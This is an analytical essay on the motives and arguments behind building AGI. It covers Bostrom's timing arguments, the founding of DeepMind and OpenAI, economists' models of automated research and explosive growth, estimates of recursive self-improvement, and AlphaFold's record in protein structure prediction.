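If AGI would bring enormous benefits, then people lose something every year they go without it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to estimate this loss for advanced technology as a whole. He started from the fact that stars give off energy that nobody uses. A civilization that could travel between stars might use this energy to support an immense number of happy lives.

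Bostrom's estimate starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which contains about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have sketched but not built, each star might power 10⁴² computing operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster could run 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. He also made an estimate that counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person. With ten billion people living around each star, the loss is still over ten trillion potential lives per second.

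Despite this seemingly overwhelming argument for speed, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety first whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can hurry or delay technology by years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would waste one part in a hundred million of it, while extinction would waste all of it. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years.

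Waiting is also dangerous if nuclear war or an engineered plague could end civilization in the meantime, so a technology that reduced those dangers might be worth having early. The argument for going slowly also works only if the loss of people who might have existed is as bad as Bostrom assumed. On a "person-affecting" view, what matters is how an action affects people who exist now or will exist anyway. Extinction is then still a disaster, but mainly because each person alive would lose some forty years of life. Bostrom saw that someone with this view might reasonably want more speed, because advanced technology could arrive in time to stop them dying of old age.

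Many years later, Bostrom (2026) worked out that case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares humanity with a patient who has severe heart disease. Surgery may kill the patient at once, but without surgery the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing if it did what its makers intended.

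His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the machine kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

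In a second model, people can wait while researchers make the machine safer. The table below, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows some of the results. The top row gives the risk of catastrophe if people launch now, and the left column gives the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

| Yearly safety progress | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
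| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | wait 8.1 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | wait 6.8 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |

In the case with 20% risk and 10% progress, a year of safety research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the loss from waiting is also two percentage points. The gain and the loss are almost equal from the start, and after about eight months waiting stops being worthwhile. Under this version of the model, launching is then the better choice, although Bostrom's formula implies an 18.6% risk of killing everybody. In the 50% and 80% cases in the same row, people wait longer but launch at the same risk.

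An annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short wait. Bostrom got it by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average, which treats people of all ages as equally likely to die this year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population per year. With that rate in the formula, people would wait until the risk fell to about 6%, which in the 20% case would take years. This correction is rough, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it shows how much the short waits depend on a simplification. In one of Bostrom's own variations, people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and the wait of 8.1 months becomes 2.6 years.

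*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk.

Some of the strongest objections concern who takes the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that most people care about what happens after they die and would not accept a large chance of human extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and is shocked that Bostrom does not mention consent. Readers made similar points on the LessWrong forum when discussing Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One added that death is not the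 worst possible outcome, since a few people might use an obedient superintelligence to enslave everyone else. Another asked why Bostrom had not given more weight to medical research that could extend lives without superintelligence.

Bostrom replied that he wanted to find out what the person-affecting view implies, and that he does not hold it all things considered. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. The paper does not recommend a policy, though he sums up its practical implications as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI, then perhaps pause before putting it to full use. It is reasonable to study one moral view at a time, and many people do care most about those now alive, but a government can use his result as a guide only if it shares that view and if superintelligence really would let people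 live for centuries.

### DeepMind

The first well-funded company with AGI as its goal came partly from these circles. Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, at University College London, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. That year they approached the investor Peter Thiel at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Elon Musk also invested early. *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.* (Kahn, 2020) gives DeepMind's mission as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else".

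At a Google event in 2015, reported by IBTimes UK, Hassabis said he wanted DeepMind to be an Apollo Programme for AI, with over a hundred scientists working towards a single goal. He described AGI as a process that turns unstructured information into "actionable knowledge". He was also curious about the mind, and thought that building an artificial intelligence and comparing it with human intelligence might explain consciousness, creativity and dreams.

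In his 2008 doctoral thesis, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, but that careful preparation might lead to an age of unprecedented prosperity. In a 2011 interview he called AI the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Someone who believes this needs a further reason to work on AGI, such as expecting others to build it anyway with less preparation.

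DeepMind's plan depended on finding a learning method that worked for many problems. In 2013 it presented a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen images and the score, and played three of them better than human experts. Lenat had prepared each of EURISKO's fields by hand, whereas DeepMind's team used the same learning method for every game without programming in the rules. This was good evidence that a learning method could be general, although each trained player had to learn its game from scratch and could play only that game.

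Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million, although DeepMind had no products or revenue. Kahn writes that Google benefited even without AGI. Google looked like the leader in AI, which helped it recruit researchers and could help it sell cloud computing. Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, improved its search engine, maps and translation.

DeepMind's route from games to "everything else" was less clear. Kavukcuoglu (2021) later gave an answer from inside the company in *Real-world challenges for AGI*. He described one system that predicts heavy rain up to 90 minutes ahead and another that controls the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. He expected algorithms to become more general as DeepMind worked on such problems, until one day a single system would help solve the rest. He also wrote that AI researchers need experts in these fields to make significant progress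 in them. Each system did one kind of job, so the two examples are much better evidence that AI can help science than that science needs AGI.

### OpenAI

The sale of DeepMind alarmed Musk. According to Kahn, he feared that Google might create a superhuman intelligence and lose control of it, and he did not want any single company to control such a technology. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a primary requirement.

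That summer Altman invited Musk to dinner at a Silicon Valley hotel with Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google Brain, and Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. In December they announced OpenAI as a nonprofit, without mentioning any aim of beating Google. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

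Donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. Musk had advised Altman in November to announce that figure because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He had also offered to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI later said it received less than a fifth of the money.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would need far more computing power than donations could buy, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. They could not agree on who would run it. In September Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk and Altman that the proposed structure would give Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He pointed out that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship. In the same email he asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk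 said he would stop funding OpenAI unless it remained a nonprofit. He left the board in early 2018, and Kahn reports that he cited the demands of his other companies and conflicts of interest with Tesla. In December 2018 he told the others that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should give up.

These emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than the announcement is, because most of them were private and some show people choosing between their aims. But they are a selection, some published by OpenAI in 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk and others released as exhibits in the case. They show that fear of Google and a wish for control were present from early on. The founders may still have been sincere about benefiting humanity, since someone who thinks AGI could give its owner enormous power has both selfish and unselfish reasons to worry about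 who owns it.

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI tried to limit the effects of rivalry. It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise was unusual for a technology company, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values were good enough and how close the rival was to AGI.

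In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped its first backers' returns at 100 times their investment. The same day, Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that the company needed more capital to build safe AGI and distribute its benefits. They compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company", which could do great good or great damage depending on its goals. Their main example of the good was a network of AI doctors with more clinical experience than any human could acquire, available to everyone at very low cost. They worried about machines with badly specified goals, malicious users, and an economy that grows without improving anyone's life.

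Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI's announcement described AGI as a system that would master more fields than any one person, as if it combined the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach, and would therefore see connections between disciplines that no human expert could. Brockman and Sutskever made the same case that summer to the journalist Karen Hao. They argued that knowledge has grown so much that people have to specialise, and that problems such as climate change require many specialists who have trouble working together. An AGI would combine all the specialities in one system. Brockman gave the example of a friend with a rare disorder whose doctors kept sending him from one specialist to the next.

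This is a better argument for generality than most of the earlier ones, because it rests on something that a collection of narrow programs might lack. It is most convincing when the necessary facts are known but scattered among people who do not talk to each other, as in a difficult diagnosis. It is weaker when nobody has the facts yet. Climate change fits the argument poorly, since much of the difficulty is getting governments and companies to pay for measures that experts already understand.

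Microsoft had its own reasons to invest. Kahn reports that it was falling behind Google in the competition for researchers and prestige, that OpenAI would spend some of the money on Microsoft's computers, and that Microsoft would be the preferred partner for selling whatever OpenAI developed on the way to AGI. The deal did not give Microsoft ownership of AGI itself. Craig Le Clair, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Kahn that the investment was about "capturing the next great pool of wealth in technology".

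Many scientists thought OpenAI was wrong to bet on ever larger neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Kahn there was no evidence that larger networks would suddenly acquire common sense. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University accused the company of manipulating the press to raise money, which OpenAI denied. Larger networks later gained many abilities that smaller ones lacked, so the bet was better than most outsiders thought, though this does not refute Lipton's accusation.

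### What the projects said they wanted, and curiosity

DeepMind and OpenAI were the most famous of many AGI projects. In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published a survey of 45 projects that were trying to build AGI or whose research was clearly heading that way. He used their websites and publications to classify their goals, size, location and work on safety. Most gave their goal as benefiting humanity (which he called "humanitarian"), advancing knowledge ("intellectualist"), or both. Most were not visibly working on safety. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and counted 72 active projects, with broadly the same pattern of goals.

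The surveys are the most systematic record of what AGI projects said in these years. They count a two-person project and DeepMind as one project each, so they do not show which goals received most of the money. They would also miss secret projects, and some projects stated no goal. Above all, they record only stated reasons, and the companies that owned many of the projects had little reason to advertise profit as the purpose of AGI.

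The intellectualist goal is more believable, partly because it is less flattering. Curiosity appears in nearly every founder's account. Hassabis wanted to understand dreams. Brockman and Sutskever's post includes two personal statements, one of which is that it was fun to watch deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, grow from a marginal subject into a major one.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever and done more than almost anyone to develop these networks, was franker. At a meeting in London in 2015, which Raffi Khatchadourian described in *The New Yorker*, Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. "I could give you the usual arguments," Hinton said, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." He was echoing J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the hydrogen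 bomb that when scientists see something "technically sweet," they go ahead and do it, and only afterwards argue about what to do with it.

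## How economists model automated research, 2017 to 2026

While DeepMind and OpenAI were raising money to build AGI, economists were finding that human research had become steadily less productive. Supporters of AGI could now argue that if progress needs ever more researchers and the population cannot grow for ever, machines may have to take over. Economists also modelled how much faster progress would then become, and some found that the speedup would be disappointingly small.

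### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, began with a piece of accounting:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity never changed, a fixed number of researchers would keep the economy growing at, say, 2% a year for ever, and permanently doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate. Most of the recent models of economic growth assumed constant research productivity. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption by dividing growth by research effort in a series of cases.

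"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research output across the American economy by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. It measured research input by dividing spending on research, software and other creative work by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between the 1930s and the 2000s that number rose 23-fold, while TFP growth fell somewhat. Research productivity, the ratio of output to input, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or more than 5% a year.

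Computer chips are the best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows around 35% a year. The industry kept up this pace for nearly half a century, but by the end it needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, with similar results for cancer and heart disease, and it also fell in more than 85% of the companies studied.

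Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell across the whole economy as well as within individual technologies. They argue that new inventions don't make up for the decline in older technologies, as electric power might have when it followed steam, because the economy-wide figures already include new inventions. One likely cause is that researchers have more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams.

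Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a blog post on the paper, questions its use of percentage growth to measure what researchers achieve. After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first one did, and it is not surprising that it takes more people. Measured by the number of transistors added, each researcher now achieves far more than before. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

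### An equation for ideas

Economists describe this pattern with an idea production function, an equation relating the growth of technology to research effort and to what people already know. A common form is:

g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and g is its growth rate. S is the number of effective researchers, which means human researchers plus machine work, counted as the number of people it could replace. The exponent λ describes how research output grows with the number of researchers. It is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the output, and lower if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances, and is 0 if it gets no harder. θ is a constant that covers everything else, such as how well people organise research.

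Suppose S grows at a steady rate n. For g to stay constant, S^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at the rate λn and the second at βg, so:

g = λ · n / β

Jones (2022) states the same result in words. The long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the degree of increasing returns. Growth therefore slows towards zero if the number of researchers stops growing, however large that number is. Human populations may stop growing, and no country can turn all its people into researchers, so machines that can do the work of researchers look very attractive.

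American research effort has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the formula gives steady growth of 4.3/3.1, or 1.4% a year. That is close to the 1.2% annual TFP growth that Jones and Tonetti (2026) report for American private business since 1950 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They use a β of 3, which they take from the published version of Bloom and colleagues' paper.

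Now suppose that machines multiply the number of effective researchers by ten overnight, after which it goes on growing at 4.3% a year. The equation then gives these results:

| Years after the rise | Growth of technology per year | Technology compared with no rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 1.00 times |
| 1 | 10.1% | 1.11 times |
| 5 | 5.1% | 1.38 times |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.58 times |
| 20 | 2.2% | 1.80 times |
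| 50 | 1.5% | 2.03 times |
| in the long run | 1.4% | 2.10 times |

With ten times as many researchers, the growth rate jumps tenfold, but each advance makes the next one harder, and the rate falls back to where it was. Technology ends up about 2.1 times (10^(1/3.1)) as advanced as it would have been, a gain equal to about 54 years of progress at the old rate. Most of that gain comes early. In the first ten years, technology advances as far as it otherwise would have in about 43.

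### Researchers that multiply

Machines might do better than a single tenfold rise, because better technology can itself produce more machine researchers. Cheaper chips run more copies of an AI system, and better algorithms run more copies on the same chips. Suppose that every 1% improvement in technology adds k% to the number of effective researchers. S is then proportional to A^k, and the equation becomes:

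g = constant × A^(λk − β)

The path of growth depends on whether λk is larger than β. If it is smaller, growth slows as technology advances, because ideas get harder to find faster than new researchers arrive. If the two are equal, technology grows at a constant rate. If λk is larger, every advance raises the growth rate, and in the model technology becomes infinite at a definite date. Physical limits would prevent that, so the result means that growth would become extremely fast before something stopped it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out the condition that λk must be larger than β.

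With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, a 1% improvement in the economy's technology would have to add more than 3.1% to the research workforce for growth to explode. The density of chips grew by 35% a year while the industry's research effort grew by about 6.8%, which implies a β of only about 0.2. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because chips improved so quickly. The two values of β are not directly comparable, since doubling the density of a chip is a much smaller achievement than doubling the productivity of an economy. Still, they help explain why people who expect an explosion usually expect it to start in computing.

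### Tasks that machines cannot do

A machine may be able to do only part of a researcher's job, so counting its work as a number of people can be misleading. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (one of Bloom's co-authors) modeled the production of goods and ideas as many tasks, all of them necessary, with machines taking over more and more of them. Growth can become explosive if machines eventually do every task, but any tasks that people still have to do can limit growth. The automated tasks become so cheap that most spending goes to the slower tasks people still do.

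The same reasoning gives a simple formula for a research project. Let f be the share of the project's time that machines can speed up, and let s be how many times faster they do that part. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. In a cell biology project that takes 100 days, a biologist might spend 80 days reading, planning, calculating and writing, and 20 waiting for cells to grow. If a machine does the thinking a thousand times faster, the 80 days shrink to about two hours, but the project still takes just over 20 days, so it goes only about five times faster. A machine that thinks only ten times faster would cut the project to 28 days. After that, growing cells faster would help much more than thinking faster.

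But the slow part could shrink. A machine might choose its experiments well enough to need fewer of them, run them in parallel, or replace some with simulations. If this cut the 20 days to five, the whole project would go nearly 20 times faster.

This reply is strong in fields where researchers now run many experiments that teach them nothing. It is weaker where the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the last, or where the process itself takes years, as in many clinical trials. Running experiments side by side also requires more equipment. Simulations contain only the laws that people already know, a limit Lenat noticed with EURISKO.

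### Explosive growth or weak links

Some researchers expect machines to overcome these limits. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could plausibly make the world economy grow by 30% a year. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the main objections and also found such growth plausible, though they thought nobody should be confident of it. In 2025 the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* uses a lower threshold for explosive growth, 20% a year.

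The central argument is that people can manufacture a machine that does a worker's job. Without AGI, an economy that builds more factories eventually runs short of people to work in them. With AGI, it could use its extra output to build machine workers, which would produce still more output and more ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with another in which advances in one field of research help the others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, machines take over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth in the model becomes infinite within six years.

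Jones and Tonetti reach a very different forecast by concentrating on "weak links", the tasks that limit output because nothing else can fully replace them. Their key number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite. If c is the share of an economy's costs that goes on certain tasks, and machines become infinitely good at them, output rises by a factor of:

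(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this equals the limit of the speed-up formula. Jones and Tonetti apply it to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and to all work someone could do remotely on a computer, which they estimate at roughly a third.

| σ | Gain from infinitely good software | Gain from infinitely good cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
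| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti think 0.3 is the most realistic value, which gives a gain of about 18% from cognitive work. But these calculations leave out the effect on research, since they assume that the infinitely good machines discover nothing that improves the remaining tasks.

They then simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas, which produce more automation. In one version, machines improve relative to workers as fast as they have in American private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. In another version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks always needed people,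 infinitely good machines for the rest would make the economy about 3.6 times larger. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

So weak links delay an explosion in this model, but they prevent it only if some are permanent. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a single number, and growth explodes if that number is greater than 1. It is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, though this would take a very long time.

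The historical estimates behind the slow version are fragile. Nobody keeps records of which tasks machines have done in each industry, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks and estimate how automated each one was in various years. They call this measurement "heroic". When they halved the estimated speed of automation, the minimum rate at which machines had outpaced workers in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also label the paper preliminary.

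Weak links explain only part of the disagreement, although *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of it to them. Davidson and colleagues also allow for bottlenecks, and find that they do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough. The two groups differ at least as much about the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti base their estimate on 70 years in which people built a separate machine for almost every job. AGI could take over many jobs at once, so history may be a poor guide to it. But the six-year forecast assumes the complete automation of software research, and whether machines can do that is one of the main points in dispute.

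In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives an example of a weak link in research itself, where computers do the calculations but people still decide which hypothesis to test. He also points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. Machines would have to strengthen almost every link in the chain to make everyone much richer, but a criminal who used AI to hack the financial system would have to break only one.

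### Whether research is the main source of value

Most founders of AGI companies named discoveries among the greatest benefits they expected. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They accept that a machine able to do all research and development (R&D) would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, even if people used it for nothing else. But they think people would gain much more by using it for ordinary work.

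From 1988 to 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. In official statistics, private R&D accounts for 0.2 percentage points of this, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about the same. Together they account for about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett calculate that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assume, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, while a 1% increase in labour would raise it by about 0.6%.

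These figures probably understate the importance of research. When a company replaces its old computers with faster ones, statisticians can record the gain as extra equipment, even though someone had to invent the faster computers first. Output is also an incomplete measure of value. A cure for a painful disease of old age might add almost nothing to the economy and still be worth a great deal to patients.

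Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to transform offices and shops before it takes over science, because a machine that could do all of a scientist's work could also do most other jobs. They went through 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of them, and for just one of the five most important. The other tasks include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies.

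This argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. AI companies understand that work better than any other and pay very high salaries for it, so they have strong reasons to automate it early.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, faster science is a weaker reason for building AGI than its advocates suggest, but the economic reason becomes stronger. They expect broad automation to speed up growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more. They also think AI companies will profit more from automating ordinary office work than from pursuing scientific genius.

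### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI systems could set off an explosion just by improving their own software. If thinking were the only input, they would put the chances at about even. But AI researchers also learn from experiments, which need a lot of computing power. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If thinking and experiments were no easier to substitute for each other than that, a software explosion would stop before making AI ten times more efficient. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

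Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how strong the feedback is now. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power for training. In the loop they study, better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort, which produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the cause changes by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

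return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is λ/β in the idea production function. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points when the computing power used for training multiplies by e, or about 2.7, and they assume that an equal improvement in algorithms has the same effect. The middle elasticity must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

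Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. From this fourfold gain over 16 points, they roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

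Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger. The true figure for these 16 points may be well below 9% per point, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them and because research needs more than engineers' time. In a survey of technical workers by METR, where Cunningham works, respondents estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain is only about 4% per point. But an average over the whole period may hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

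The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the estimate of 9% would exceed. Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

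Crossing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion either. AI might improve only some of the algorithms that matter, and progress would then stall when the others became the bottleneck. Software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Some algorithms may also help only when companies have more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call a brief acceleration that ends at such limits a "growth spurt".

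AI might also get rapidly better at writing efficient code, which a computer can check immediately, without getting much better at the messier work that most of the economy and most of science depend on. AI research could then accelerate while research on diseases continued much as before.

However, revenue could strengthen the feedback, because more capable models earn more money, which companies use to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop and say it already operates inside individual firms, but they leave it out of the calculation that gives the 15% threshold.

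Outsiders also cannot judge the strength of the feedback from how quickly new models appear. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which presents another mathematical model, shows that AI can advance rapidly without a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. If companies share their improvements, the industry as a whole can have a loop even when no single company does. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running models. They found no public figures on how companies divide these budgets.

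## Whether science needs a general system or specialised tools, 2018 to 2026

Economists who model automated research measure how much work machines do, but mostly don't specify whether one general system or many specialised tools do it. The scientific case for AGI depends on the general system being the better choice. Supporters and opponents of AGI both cite Google DeepMind's AlphaFold as evidence.

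### What AlphaFold did

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA cheaply, but finding one protein's shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that biologists had determined about 100,000 structures, out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the public archive, often for just a fragment.

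AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins, many of them from other species. It can also use the known structures of similar proteins. The related sequences help because, as *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. If a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may work only if its neighbour shrinks. Two positions that keep changing together are therefore probably close in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

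AlphaFold keeps a table of how every pair of amino acids is related and updates it many times. The entries have to be consistent. If A is 5 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A cannot be more than 10 units from C, so AlphaFold updates each pair using the other two pairs in a triangle. Another part starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and turns each one until they form a structure. AlphaFold feeds this structure back into itself to refine it. The output is the position of every atom except hydrogen, with an estimate of how reliable each part is.

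Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold in CASP, a contest held every two years. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have found, or are about to find, but have not released, and entrants have three weeks to predict the structures. An earlier version of AlphaFold did well in 2018. In 2020, the new version's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms. On 3,144 protein chains whose structures biologists published after AlphaFold's training data ended, its median error was 1.46 ångströms.

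In 2021 Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute began publishing AlphaFold's predicted protein structures in a free database, which grew to more than 200 million within about a year. Other groups built similar programs, including ESMFold, which has a database of 617 million predictions, according to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*. Biologists now often look up a predicted structure before they plan an experiment, and they have fitted predictions into blurred microscope images of very large structures, such as the pores that let molecules into the cell nucleus. For AlphaFold, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

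AlphaFold has not replaced experiments. In its first set of predictions for human proteins, it placed only 58% of the amino acids with confidence, partly because some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found substantial errors in about 10% of the parts AlphaFold had predicted with the highest confidence. Such errors matter to someone designing a drug to fit a small pocket in a protein. Researchers also can't tell from a structure whether blocking the protein will help a patient. A new version in 2024 can also predict structures that include DNA and drug-like molecules, but Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company founded in 2021 to design drugs with such models, has not yet brought a drug to market.

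AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can speed up a step of research, but much weaker evidence that AI has sped up medicine. It also doesn't show that other steps would be as easy to automate. Its developers had a precise question, about 100,000 known protein structures that biologists had collected over decades, and a blind test. Researchers studying why one patient's dementia progresses faster than another's have none of these.

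### The case for one general system

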